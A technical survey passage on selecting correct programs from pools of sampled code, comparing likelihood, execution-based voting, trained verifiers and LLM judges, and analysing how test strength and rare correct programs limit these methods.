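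| Tests and voting | 70.1 | 69.3 | 38.7 |
| Tests, voting and likelihood | 70.6 | 69.2 | 33.4 |
| Any of the 50 | 76.2 | 72.0 | 44.1 |

On HumanEval+, likelihood alone recovered 18% of the available improvement, the supplied tests 64%, and tests with voting 87%. Adding likelihood to tests and voting raised the last figure to 88%. Even the 18% overstates the value of likelihood, because sampling at temperature 1.6 makes a random program much worse than a greedy one, and choosing the likeliest of 50 samples did no better than generating a single greedy program.

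The pattern holds for two other models in the paper, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeekCoder-6.7B. Across the three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, likelihood added an average of 5.7 points to a random choice, 0.3 points to the tests, and nothing to tests with voting. The six changes in that last average range from −0.6 to +0.5 points.

Likelihood looks somewhat better when the original benchmark tests decide which programs are correct. By that measure, using likelihood along with the supplied tests scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than using the supplied tests alone in all six cases. Some of the extra programs selected with likelihood therefore passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones.

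The LiveCodeBench column contains an oddity. Adding likelihood to tests and voting lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, from 38.7% to 33.4%. A fall is possible because Li, Fernandes and colleagues multiply the signals. For a pool of N programs, the score of program y is

$$\text{score}(y)=f(y)\cdot\frac1N\sum_{z\in\text{pool}}\mathbf 1[y\text{ and }z\text{ give the same outputs}]$$

where f(y) is 0 if y fails a supplied test. Otherwise it is 1, or the length-adjusted probability when likelihood is included. Suppose ten of the 50 programs agree and have a probability of 0.6 per token, while eight others agree and have 0.8. The scores are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128, so the smaller group wins. Likelihood can overturn a close vote in this way, for better or worse.

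Still, a loss of 5.3 points is hard to reconcile with the rest of the column, where adding likelihood gained 3.0 points over a random choice, 0.5 over voting and 2.9 over the tests. The paper doesn't explain it. The LiveCodeBench results average only two runs on 283 problems, so this one result is weak evidence that adding likelihood hurts performance.

Voting used inputs from the tests that later decided which programs were correct, as in the MBPP experiment by Shi and colleagues. A user would not have this advantage. Here voting used all of the test inputs, so the programs in each group were either all correct or all wrong, and likelihood could help only by changing which group won. Li, Fernandes and colleagues found that about 20 inputs were enough for the best results on HumanEval+ and five on MBPP+, but those inputs also came from the benchmarks.

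A more basic reason to expect little from this combination is that group size already reflects the model's confidence in a behaviour. The probability of a single program's text is a noisier measure of the same confidence.

A more local measure of confidence might add information, since an average over the whole program can hide a few very uncertain tokens near a bug. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested this by averaging confidence over only the least certain 10% of each program's tokens. On HumanEval+, the distributions for correct and wrong programs were still close together. On BigCodeBench, two models' wrong programs had substantially higher confidence than their correct ones, even in these tokens.

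### Why Coder-Reviewer beat voting in 2022

In *DOCE*, voting without filtering beat Coder-Reviewer by 9.0 points on HumanEval+, 14.7 on MBPP+ and 7.8 on LiveCodeBench. In 2022, however, Zhang and colleagues had found that Coder-Reviewer often beat voting.

Li, Fernandes and colleagues point to the filter as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues kept every program that produced some output on the supplied inputs, right or wrong, while the *DOCE* filter keeps only those whose output is right. This difference explains why filtered voting did so well in the later study, but not why voting was ahead there without a filter.

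The inputs probably matter more. The 2022 study used few inputs for voting, while *DOCE* used all the inputs from the evaluation tests. Six of the eight programs in the invented pool return 2 on the input `[3, 1, 2]`, so a vote on that input alone groups two correct programs with four wrong ones, though Coder-Reviewer can still rank those six programs.

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) measured how the choice of inputs affects voting on fixed pools of 100 programs from Gemini models. A model listed ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote five inputs of each kind. For Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval+, voting on these 50 inputs was correct on 97.2% of tasks, compared with 89.4% for random inputs and 86.6% for the one to three examples in the task description. For each of the other two models, the gain over the supplied examples was about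 4 points.

The ranking also depends on which method uses a filter. In the *DOCE* table, Coder-Reviewer with the supplied tests scores 61.3%, well above the 49.5% for voting without them. The two studies also used different models and temperatures, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole disagreement.

### LEVER and the use of execution results

A separately trained verifier is a different source of confidence from the generator's likelihood. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *Lever*, trained small verifiers that read the task, the program and the result of running it. Their method, LEVER, works as follows:

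1. The generator samples programs, and the software deletes exact duplicates.
2. The software runs each remaining program and records its result or error message.
3. The verifier estimates the probability that the program is correct.
4. The software multiplies this estimate by the generator's probability for the program.
5. It adds up the products for all programs with the same result and returns a program with the highest total.

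For a task x, a set S of distinct programs and a result E(y), the score of program y is

$$R(y)=\sum_{\substack{z\in S\\E(z)=E(y)}}P_{\text{generator}}(z\mid x)\;P_{\text{verifier}}(\text{correct}\mid x,z,E(z))$$

The verifiers had about 0.5% as many parameters as the generator. Ni and colleagues trained them on the generator's own programs, labelling each one by whether its result matched the right answer. When they instead used the generator as the verifier, prompting it with a few worked examples, it did worse than choosing by likelihood.

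The table compares LEVER with choosing the most probable program after removing those that crash. Codex002 generates the programs. For WikiTableQuestions, it writes SQL database queries to answer questions about tables, and for GSM8K, it writes Python to solve school mathematics problems. The last column gives the points lost when the verifier does not receive the results of running the programs.

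| Dataset | Greedy (%) | Likelihood, crashes removed (%) | LEVER (%) | Loss without results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 3.0 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.8 | 6.6 |
| GSM8K | 67.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| MBPP | 62.0 | 60.2 | 68.9 | 5.6 |

LEVER was 4.6 to 11.9 points more accurate than choosing programs by likelihood. Much of this gain remained when the verifier could not see the programs' results, above all on GSM8K, where a reader can check a few lines of arithmetic without running them. Results mattered more on WikiTableQuestions and MBPP, whose samples contained more errors, and with weaker generators. When CodeGen wrote the programs, hiding the results lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 43.0% on Spider and from 22.1% to 13.4% on GSM8K.

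A result can show that a program is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. If a question asks for a list of names and the query returns a number, the query is probably wrong. This check fails when both results look plausible. For example, one question asks which county ranks first by median family income. The correct query sorts from highest to lowest and returns "sanders", while a wrong one leaves out the word `desc` and returns "jefferson". Both are county names, and the verifier ranked the wrong query higher.

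The verifier needs training examples of the same kind of task, but only 250 were enough to improve accuracy by 1.7 to 10.0 points. Its effect also depends on which generator wrote the examples. A GSM8K verifier trained on programs by InCoder, only about 2% of which were correct, lowered Codex002's accuracy from 72.1% to 70.0%. One trained on Codex002's own programs raised it to 83.7%.

#### Where likelihood beats voting

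Ni and colleagues also compared likelihood with voting after removing programs that crashed. The results differ between SQL and Python.

| Generator and dataset | Language | Likelihood (%) | Voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder, Spider | SQL | 41.2 | 37.4 |
| CodeGen, Spider | SQL | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| Codex002, WikiTableQuestions | SQL | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| InCoder, GSM8K | Python | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| CodeGen, GSM8K | Python | 11.4 | 14.2 |

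Wrong queries often return the same result, because many different mistakes produce 0 or an empty table. Voting by result treats these coincidences as support, whereas a query's likelihood doesn't depend on how many other queries return the same result. On Spider, LEVER did slightly better with InCoder and CodeGen when it scored each query separately instead of adding up the scores of queries with the same result. On GSM8K, adding up the scores helped both generators.

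Likelihood does not always have the advantage on SQL. Voting was slightly ahead on WikiTableQuestions, and Ni and colleagues list earlier Spider results of 75.2% for MBR-Exec and 74.5% for Coder-Reviewer.

#### Separating the best candidates

The generator's probability may still be useful after the verifier has removed the obvious failures. Ni and colleagues ranked programs by each model's score and measured what share were correct as they kept fewer of the top-ranked programs. The verifier was generally better at ranking bad programs low, but on three of the four datasets it separated correct from wrong programs poorly among the highest-ranked ones, and the generator did better there. The product of the two probabilities gave the best ranking on all four datasets.

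They suggest that a small verifier cannot tell the top-ranked programs apart because they have similar forms and results, such as numbers in the same range. The generator is about 200 times larger and may capture details the verifier misses.

This is the best evidence in the paper for keeping the generator's probability, but the ranking apparently mixes programs from different tasks. A generator that assigns higher probabilities on easy tasks would do well in such a ranking, even if its probabilities could not distinguish between two candidates for the same task. The ablations do not include a version of LEVER without the generator's probability, so they do not show how much it contributed to the final choices.

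### The invented pool with a verifier

The scale of the generator's probability can matter as much as its accuracy. In the invented pool, D has a summed log-probability of −7 and A has −12, so the wrong program, D, is e^5, or about 148, times as probable as A. If programs are ranked by this probability multiplied by a verifier's score, A would outrank D only if the verifier scored D below about 0.007, even if it gave A a perfect score of 1.

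Suppose the verifier gives 0.9 to A and B and 0.6 to D and E. With the raw probabilities, the wrong group wins by about 99 to 1, and nearly all of its score comes from D. B contributes almost nothing to the correct group because it is 60 tokens long.

The mean log-probabilities are −0.5 for A, −0.4 for B, −0.35 for D and −0.45 for E, which correspond to token probabilities of 0.61, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.64. The two groups then score

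$$0.9\,(0.61+0.67)\approx1.15,\qquad 0.6\,(0.70+0.64)\approx0.81$$

and the method returns a correct program. If the verifier gave all four programs the same score, the wrong group would win narrowly, by 1.34 to 1.28 before multiplying by that score. The token probabilities are so close together that the total mostly reflects the number of distinct programs in each group and the verifier's opinion of them.

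Ni and colleagues used the length-adjusted probability for GSM8K and MBPP and the raw probability for the two SQL datasets. They chose between the two measures using development data, and attribute the difference to the fact that Python programs vary more in length.

### Judging circuits with and without test results

LEVER gives its verifier the execution results before it judges a program. The alternative is to collect the judgment and the test results separately and combine them only in the final ranking. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared both arrangements in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*. Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits, and a Verilog test is a program, called a testbench, that feeds signals into the circuit and checks the output. Models write testbenches badly, so the experiment covers a case where running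 the code gives poor evidence.

Nine models each wrote ten candidates per problem for two benchmarks, VerilogEval-v2 with 156 problems and ResBench with 56. A trained judge with 4 billion parameters read each candidate three times and answered yes or no. The same small model wrote tests from the task description, with similar testbenches from a large collection as examples. The software then grouped the candidates that passed and failed the same tests. The score of a group C is

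$$S(C)=0.6\times\text{share of tests passed}+0.4\times\max_{y\in C}F(y)$$

where F(y) is the share of the three readings in which the judge approved y. The method takes the group with the highest score and returns the program in it that the judge approved most often.

In the invented pool, suppose again that one of three written tests wrongly expects 5 for `[5, 5, 4]`. A and B then pass only two tests, while D and E pass all three. If the judge approves A every time but D and E only once each, the correct group (A and B) scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, and the wrong group (D and E) scores 0.6 + 0.13 = 0.73. Discarding every program that failed a test would remove both correct programs.

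| Choice | VerilogEval-v2 (%) | ResBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy program | 53.99 | 53.18 |
| Written tests only | 57.98 | 62.50 |
| Judge only | 62.77 | 63.10 |
| Judge sees the test results | 60.61 | 63.69 |
| Judge and tests kept separate | 65.10 | 68.25 |
| Any of the ten | 71.30 | 77.78 |

Adding the judge to the tests gained 7.1 points on VerilogEval-v2 and 5.8 on ResBench, far more than likelihood added in *DOCE*. Adding the tests to the judge gained 2.3 and 5.2 points. The written tests rejected 47.3% of the correct programs on one benchmark and 49.6% on the other, and accepted 12.8% and 6.6% of the wrong ones. About a quarter of the groups contained both correct and wrong programs, so the judge could also help by choosing within a group.

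Choosing programs by the generator's own probability did not help. For the six of nine models where this probability was available, the chosen programs averaged 35.5% on VerilogEval-v2 and 39.9% on ResBench, while greedy programs averaged 41.8% and 45.5%. The fact that a trained judge helps a lot is therefore no reason to expect that token probabilities will.

#### What the judge lost by seeing the results

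Keeping the two kinds of evidence separate improved results by 1.3 to 7.7 points for all nine models on both benchmarks. On VerilogEval-v2, the judge that saw test results did worse than the one that saw only the code. Yang and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it tended to approve programs that passed, even when they had faults the tests did not cover, and to reject programs that failed, even when the test was at fault.

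They support the separation with an argument from information theory. Let Y be whether a program is correct, E its test results and R the judge's verdict. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it satisfies

$$I(Y;E,R)=I(Y;E)+I(Y;R\mid E)$$

The last term is what the judge adds once the test results are known. If the judge then revises its verdict to R′, using only R and E, the revision cannot contain more information about Y than R and E already did:

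$$I(Y;R'\mid E)\le I(Y;R\mid E)$$

If the revised verdict only repeats the test results, the left-hand side is zero. The argument does not cover a judge that examines the outputs and finds something it had missed in the code. It also does not guarantee that fixed weights such as 0.6 and 0.4 use the information well.

LEVER's verifier did benefit from seeing results, but it differed from the Verilog judge in two ways. Ni and colleagues trained it on results, and they showed it the programs' actual outputs, which are facts about the programs. The Verilog judge had learned to judge code alone, and the experimenters changed only its prompt, adding passes, failures and error messages from unreliable tests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge trained to distrust bad tests might do better.

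#### Errors shared by the judge and the tests

A second source of evidence helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but the tests and the judge shared some of theirs. On VerilogEval-v2 pools with both correct and wrong candidates, the tests led to a wrong program 38.1% of the time and the judge chose one 24.8% of the time. Both went wrong together 16.1% of the time, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were unrelated. The judge was wrong in 42% of cases where the tests led to a wrong choice, but in only 14% where they led to a correct one. Hard problems cause some of this overlap. An ambiguous specification can also mislead the test writer and the judge in the same way. Joint failures were most common for circuits whose behaviour depends on a stored state, occurring in 25.8% of pools, and the specifications for these circuits often leave the reset behaviour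 unstated.

The judge was also inconsistent. It gave different scores to 15.3% of pairs of correct programs for the same problem on VerilogEval-v2, and to 27.4% on ResBench. Some of these pairs had identical text. Giving each group one score removes the inconsistency among its members when choosing a group, but if that score is the highest any member received, one mistaken approval can promote a wrong group. Using the mean instead lowered accuracy by about half a point.

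The combined method did not consistently help GPT-5, the strongest generator. On VerilogEval-v2, it solved 84.0% of the problems, while GPT-5's greedy programs solved 85.9%. On ResBench, it raised GPT-5's score from 73.2% to 76.8%, a difference of two problems. Choosing a program took 15 to 20 seconds per problem, compared with about 2 seconds to write one greedy program.

### Breaking ties and handling errors

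Confidence can also be used only to break ties, when the execution evidence is equal. Studies break ties in different ways, often without testing the rule they use. Shi and colleagues take the program with the highest summed log-probability, Ni and colleagues choose at random, and Li, Fernandes and colleagues take whichever tied program the model wrote first. Jiang, Yi and Zhu return the shortest program in the winning group. Yang and colleagues break ties between groups by the share of tests passed, then by the judge's score, and finally by group size.

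In the invented pool, choosing the program with the highest mean gives D, which is wrong, just as choosing the highest sum did. Choosing the shortest program would also give D, which is short because it omits the step of removing duplicates.

Ties between groups become less common as the pool grows. The choice of program within a group can matter at any pool size, but only if the inputs did not separate correct programs from wrong ones.

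How a vote treats errors can affect its accuracy far more than how it breaks ties. Model-written inputs sometimes break the rules of the task, and a correct program may then crash. Jiang, Yi and Zhu tested a strict vote that discards any program that fails on a generated input. In one setting, with 50 programs per task from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it solved only 43.9% of HumanEval+. Three rules that kept programs with occasional errors solved 92.7% to 93.3% from the same programs. The first weights each vote by the share of inputs on which the program ran successfully, the second records the type of error as if it were an output, and the third is MBR-Exec.

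### Combining votes and judges for database queries

Several recent systems for writing SQL combine execution with a model's judgment, which makes sense because wrong queries often return the same result. *XiYan-SQL* (2025) trains a model to choose among candidate queries. On the database benchmark BIRD, it reports that voting on results reached 69.8% and that the trained model did about 3% better.

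The judge in *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) compares one query from each of the largest groups. A query's score is its group's share of the vote times the share of comparisons it wins. A query with 60% of the vote that wins 40% of its comparisons scores 0.24, and one with 25% of the vote that wins all of them scores 0.25, so a clear judgment can overturn a large majority. The judge's prompt also states which query has more votes, so the vote counts twice, once in the formula and once through its influence on the judge. The Verilog results suggest that this could weaken the judge's contribution, though those tasks are different.

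*LuthorSQL* (2026) uses execution only to remove failed queries, and chooses among the rest by a validator's score. The validator's input is the database structure, the question and the query, and excludes the generator's ranking and the result of running the query. The system returns the highest-scoring query that finishes in time and produces at least one value. Training still uses execution, because it includes slightly altered queries that run normally but return a wrong answer.

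A judge can also be reserved for doubtful cases. *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025) uses the number of votes as a measure of confidence and asks a model to compare queries only when that number is low. This saves model calls on easy questions, but it cannot catch a mistake that most of the queries share, because the number of votes is then high and the model is not called.

### Pools written by several models

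Confidence scores are harder to use when different models wrote the candidates. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) points out that models are not calibrated to one another, so a probability of 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. It therefore compares the programs' text and behaviour instead of voting with the models' probabilities.

Agreement can mislead because different models often make the same mistake. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) calls this the popularity trap and found that choosing the outputs most similar to the others fell into it. Selecting varied outputs for testing worked better. Choosing by confidence scores also behaved more as expected, and the paper suggests that these scores may help avoid the trap. If so, confidence would help decide which outputs to test first when testing them all is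 impractical, but this does not show that it improves the choice after the tests have run.

### Recent models and the room left for confidence

Any extra signal can now improve results only a little on easy benchmarks. Jiang, Yi and Zhu tested three Gemini models, each at three levels of reasoning, on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Their three tolerant voting rules gave statistically indistinguishable results in all 18 settings. They put the rate of failures caused by selection at 1.5% to 2.7%, so even perfect use of confidence could have added no more than that. On MBPP+, the best of the three rules scored between 1.4 points below and 0.6 points above taking the first valid program.

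Voting leaves more room for improvement on contest problems. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) drew 64 programs per LiveCodeBench problem and gave credit for partial agreement between outputs. For a small Qwen3 model without a long reasoning trace, voting raised accuracy from 30.8% to 41.2%. The pools contained a correct program for 48.9% of problems, so voting achieved 57% of the improvement possible from choosing among these programs.

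They also compared voting with the tournament that Samadi and colleagues had used on olympiad problems, in which a model judges programs from different groups. For the small Qwen3 model that writes long reasoning traces, a single sample averaged 37.7%, and the tournament reached 52.7%. Voting matched or beat the tournament across the models tested, without calling a judge. In the olympiad experiment, however, the same kind of tournament had beaten voting by a wide margin.

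Two differences probably explain the reversal. Launer and colleagues voted on the benchmark's own test inputs, which favours voting just as it did in *DOCE*, and their judges were mostly small models. The olympiad problems were also much harder for the model that attempted them, so its largest group of agreeing programs was usually wrong. Agreement is not always reliable on LiveCodeBench either. When Launer and colleagues trained the small model to match the majority's outputs, its average accuracy rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%, but the share of problems for which at least one of 64 programs was correct fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. They attribute the lack of further improvement to the training rewarding programs that agreed on wrong answers.

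## How test strength and rare correct programs change the choice

In the Verilog experiment, where the tests were unreliable, a trained judge raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points. In *DOCE*, likelihood added almost nothing to supplied tests and voting. The judge and likelihood differ in quality as signals, but the tests also left different amounts of room for improvement. That depends on how many wrong programs pass the tests and how many candidates are correct to begin with.

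### The chance that a passing program is correct

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, s the share of correct programs that pass the tests, and f the share of wrong programs that pass. A fraction ps of the pool is then correct and passes, while (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. If a user picks at random among the programs that pass, the chance of getting a correct one is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

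If there are 1,000 candidates with p = 0.3 and s = 1, all 300 correct programs pass. If f is 0.05, 35 of the 700 wrong programs pass too, so the chance that a passing program is correct is 300/335, or 90%. If f is 0.5, 350 wrong programs pass and the chance is 46%.

Now add a confidence signal, such as a reviewer's approval, that is twice as common among correct programs as among wrong ones. Its effect is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of correct to wrong:

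$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s}{f}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last factor is 2. With the strong tests, it moves the odds from 300:35 to 600:35 and raises the chance from 90% to 94%. With the weak tests, it moves the odds from 300:350 to 600:350 and raises the chance from 46% to 63%, a much larger gain. Replacing the weak tests with the strong ones multiplies the odds by ten. Matching that would take more than three separate signals that each double the odds.

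### When the signal and the tests share errors

Multiplying the factors assumes that the signal and the tests err independently. If they don't, the last factor has to be measured on programs that have already passed the tests. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones, so that approval doubles the odds that a program is correct. The wrong programs that pass the tests may be the ones that look right, and the reviewer may approve 80% of those too, in which case approval adds no information. If the reviewer approves 90% of them, approval lowers the chance that the program is correct in the weak-test case from 46% to 43%. The Verilog judge had a milder form of this problem, since it was wrong more often where the tests also led to a wrong choice.

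Asking more reviewers does not necessarily help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to mathematics problems. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.84. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, which lowered the multiplier to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the mistake. The judges' errors overlapped less on graduate-level science questions, where nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

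### Why more samples stop helping

Iyengar also derives what happens as the pool grows. Write A for ps + (1 − p)f, the chance that any one sample passes. If the user draws N independent samples, picks at random among those that pass and counts an empty result as a failure, then

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{ps}{A}\left[1-(1-A)^N\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one program passes, and the fraction in front is the chance that a passing program is correct. More samples raise only the bracket, so the fraction is the upper limit. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.5, the chance of choosing a correct program is 45% with four samples, and the limit is 46%. With f = 0.05, the chance is 72% with four samples and 88% with ten, and the limit is 90%.

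Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They accepted programs that passed the original benchmark tests, then used the extended tests to decide which were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For some models, passing programs were correct less often than a single sample from GPT-4o, so even unlimited sampling could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

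On HumanEval+, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the tests (f) rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A weaker model's passing programs can still be wrong more often, because it writes so many more wrong programs. If a model is right 5% of the time and f = 0.015, 78% of its passing programs are correct, compared with 95% for a model that is right 85% of the time with f = 0.31. A fixed set of tests rejects a smaller share of wrong programs when a stronger model writes them, so an old estimate of f can be badly out of date.

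#### Later passes are worse

If a user keeps sampling until a program passes, one that passes on a late attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes early. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard tasks. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard, and samples are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. They set f at 0.25 and s at 1. With these values, the formula gives a passing program a 96% chance of being correct on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. Nearly all the easy tasks end at the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

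Whether to continue therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If the harm equals the benefit of a correct program, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. If a wrong program is no worse than an empty result, another attempt can't hurt. In their HumanEval+ runs, Stroebl and colleagues counted each wrong program returned as four times as harmful as a correct one was beneficial, and the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. The share of wrong passes also rose much faster for some models than for others, and they found no reason for the difference.

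### When correct programs are rare

Suppose only 2% of samples are correct. A pool of 100 contains at least one correct program 87% of the time, and two on average. Suppose also that 30 of the 100 share one mistake. Output voting will return that mistake. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* gives an upper bound on the chance that a vote over N samples picks the right answer, where p₁ is its share of the samples and p₂ the larger share of some wrong answer:

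$$P(\text{vote is right})\le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_2}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

If correct programs make up 2% of samples and the most common mistake makes up 30%, the bound for 100 samples is below one in ten million. If the most common mistake makes up only 5%, the bound is 51% for 100 samples and 0.1% for 1,000.

Whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on how common the program is. The next table shows how the same pool of 100 programs does on two sets of tests, with s = 1.

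| | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass, on average | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong programs that pass, on average | about 10 | about 1 |
| Chance that a passing program is correct | 17% | 67% |
| The same, with a signal that doubles the odds | 29% | 80% |
| Success from 100 samples | 17% | 64% |
| Success from 200 samples | 17% | 67% |

With the weaker tests, drawing another hundred samples adds no points and using the confidence signal adds 12. Switching to the better tests adds 47.

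The averages don't show that programs with the same mistake pass or fail together, because they give the same outputs. If the 30 copies fail a test, they are all removed, and if they pass, f is at least 0.3. A vote would favour the two correct programs in the table, which agree with each other, if the ten wrong survivors each had a different mistake, but the wrong programs would win if all ten had the same one.

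#### Repeated sampling in practice

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from choosing an answer by voting or with a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

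The best-known code result in "Large Language Monkeys" is on SWE-bench Lite, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The 56% is oracle accuracy, the share of issues where at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests.

A reader may still recognise a rare correct answer. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found it sound in over 90% of them. Even on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 answers checked had valid reasoning, and three of the other four were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

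However, a reader can only choose among the responses already sampled. With 16 responses per question, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that the majority was right 78.4% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, only new samples could have helped.

### A study of seven test strengths

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the tests on 28 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solves occasionally but less than 70% of the time. The weakest of their seven test sets accepts every program. Three artificial sets reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the other three are the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, and both together. They scored each method by the share of accepted programs that were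 correct, the quantity in the formula.

Drawing more samples helped mainly when the tests were strong. Voting depended on whether the correct programs formed the largest group. The study lists the rank of the correct group for each problem, based on 512 samples:

| Samples that were correct | Problems | Rank of the correct group |
|---|---|---|
| 43% to 69% | 10 | First |
| 11% to 30% | 9 | Second to fourth |
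| 1% to 6% | 7 | Second to eleventh |
| Under 1% | 2 | 21st and 37th |

Incorrect programs therefore outvoted correct ones on all 18 problems that the model solved less than 30% of the time. On most of them, the correct group still ranked fairly high by size. Keeping the ten largest groups, as AlphaCode did, would have kept the correct one on 25 of the 28 problems, though picking it out would still have required a test or a reader.

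The researchers' method trains the model on one problem at a time. One copy of the model writes related practice problems and another learns to solve them, without using the target problem's tests. This training raised accuracy by 35 percentage points when no tests were used to filter the final programs. Almost all of the gain came from problems the model already solved more than 10% of the time. On the nine harder problems, the method gained almost nothing, and under the strongest tests it did slightly worse than sampling from the untrained model. When correct programs were very rare, sampling from the untrained model and filtering with strong tests worked better.

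The comparison somewhat favours the training method. If the tests rejected all eight final programs, plain sampling scored zero, but the training method kept its score from an earlier stage of training. Training also took 50 steps of 384 attempts for each problem, far more computation than drawing eight samples.

#### Do rare correct programs also have low probability?

The table shows that rare correct programs end up in small groups. The evidence on token probability is less direct, because Yoshiyama and colleagues report the sizes of the groups but not the log-probabilities of the programs in them. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* that a model splits its probability among programs that behave identically, so a large group can consist of programs that are each improbable. If the model always writes a rare correct program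 the same way, that text might well outrank every version of a common mistake. Ranking by likelihood probably favours common mistakes on average, since a model writes texts in proportion to their probability, but that is my inference, not a measured result.

### What one wrong expected output does

So far s has been 1. On most test inputs, all correct programs give the same answer, so they all fail if the test expects a different one. A filter that requires every test to pass then has s = 0, and the chance of choosing a correct program is zero however large the pool is. A confidence signal can't fix this, since it can only rank the programs that are left.

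Adding tests therefore has two opposing effects. If each test independently exposes a wrong program with probability d, the program passes all K tests with probability (1 − d)^K, a formula *CVeDRL* (2026) also uses. But if each expected output is right with probability 0.95, all K are right with probability 0.95^K. The table applies both formulas to the pool of 100 programs with p = 0.02, using d = 0.2.

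| Tests | f | All expected outputs right | Success if they are | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 60% | 16% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 36% | 61% | 22% |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 13% | 86% | 11% |

Going from 20 tests to 40 makes the strict filter, which rejects any program that fails a test, worse. Ranking programs by how many tests they pass is safer. If one of 20 tests has the wrong expected output, a correct program passes 19, while a typical wrong program passes about 16.

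Even published benchmarks have enough faulty tests to matter. Brown and colleagues ran known solutions to 122 CodeContests problems, and 35 of the problems had at least one solution that was listed as correct but failed the tests. On 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, the tests gave different results for the same fix on different runs. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 MBPP+ tasks where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it, mostly because the code that compares outputs was faulty.

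More elaborate statistics can partly allow for bad tests. *B4* (Chen, 2024) estimates which group of programs is right from the whole table of passes and failures, together with assumptions about how often programs and tests are correct. In the hardest settings, it beat the best simple rule by up to 50% in relative terms. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) replaced B4's approximate calculation with an exact one. At the default settings, this changed the choice in none of 4,035 comparisons on a fresh archive of test results. Under 80 other sets of assumptions, it changed the choice in 85 of 107,600 comparisons, and these changes helped about as often as they hurt. Once a rule makes reasonable use of the table, further improvement has to come from better assumptions or new evidence.

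### Choosing between samples, tests and review

A user rarely knows p, s or f for a new task, but running the pool gives clues about them. The table lists these clues in the order I would check them. It follows from the formula and the experiments above, but nobody has tested it as a complete procedure.

| What the runs show | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A test gives different results for the same program | An unstable test | Repair or drop it |
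| Most programs fail one test with the same output | A wrong expected output, or a shared mistake | Work out that output independently |
| Nothing passes, and the failures vary | Correct programs are rare or absent | Draw more samples, or change the prompt or model |
| Several programs pass but disagree on new inputs | The tests are too weak | Add tests on those inputs |
| They disagree only where the description is silent | An ambiguous task | Ask the user |
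| All survivors agree on many varied inputs | A correct program, or a shared misreading | Get a review from someone who didn't write the tests |

Faulty tests should be fixed first because they waste any later spending. More samples are worth buying when few programs pass and the tests rarely accept wrong ones. The public tests of CodeContests mostly meet both conditions. In Iyengar's experiment, the success rate there rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the budget per task grew from the price of 4 small-model samples to that of 256. With tests this strong, a user can stop at the first program that passes, which saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

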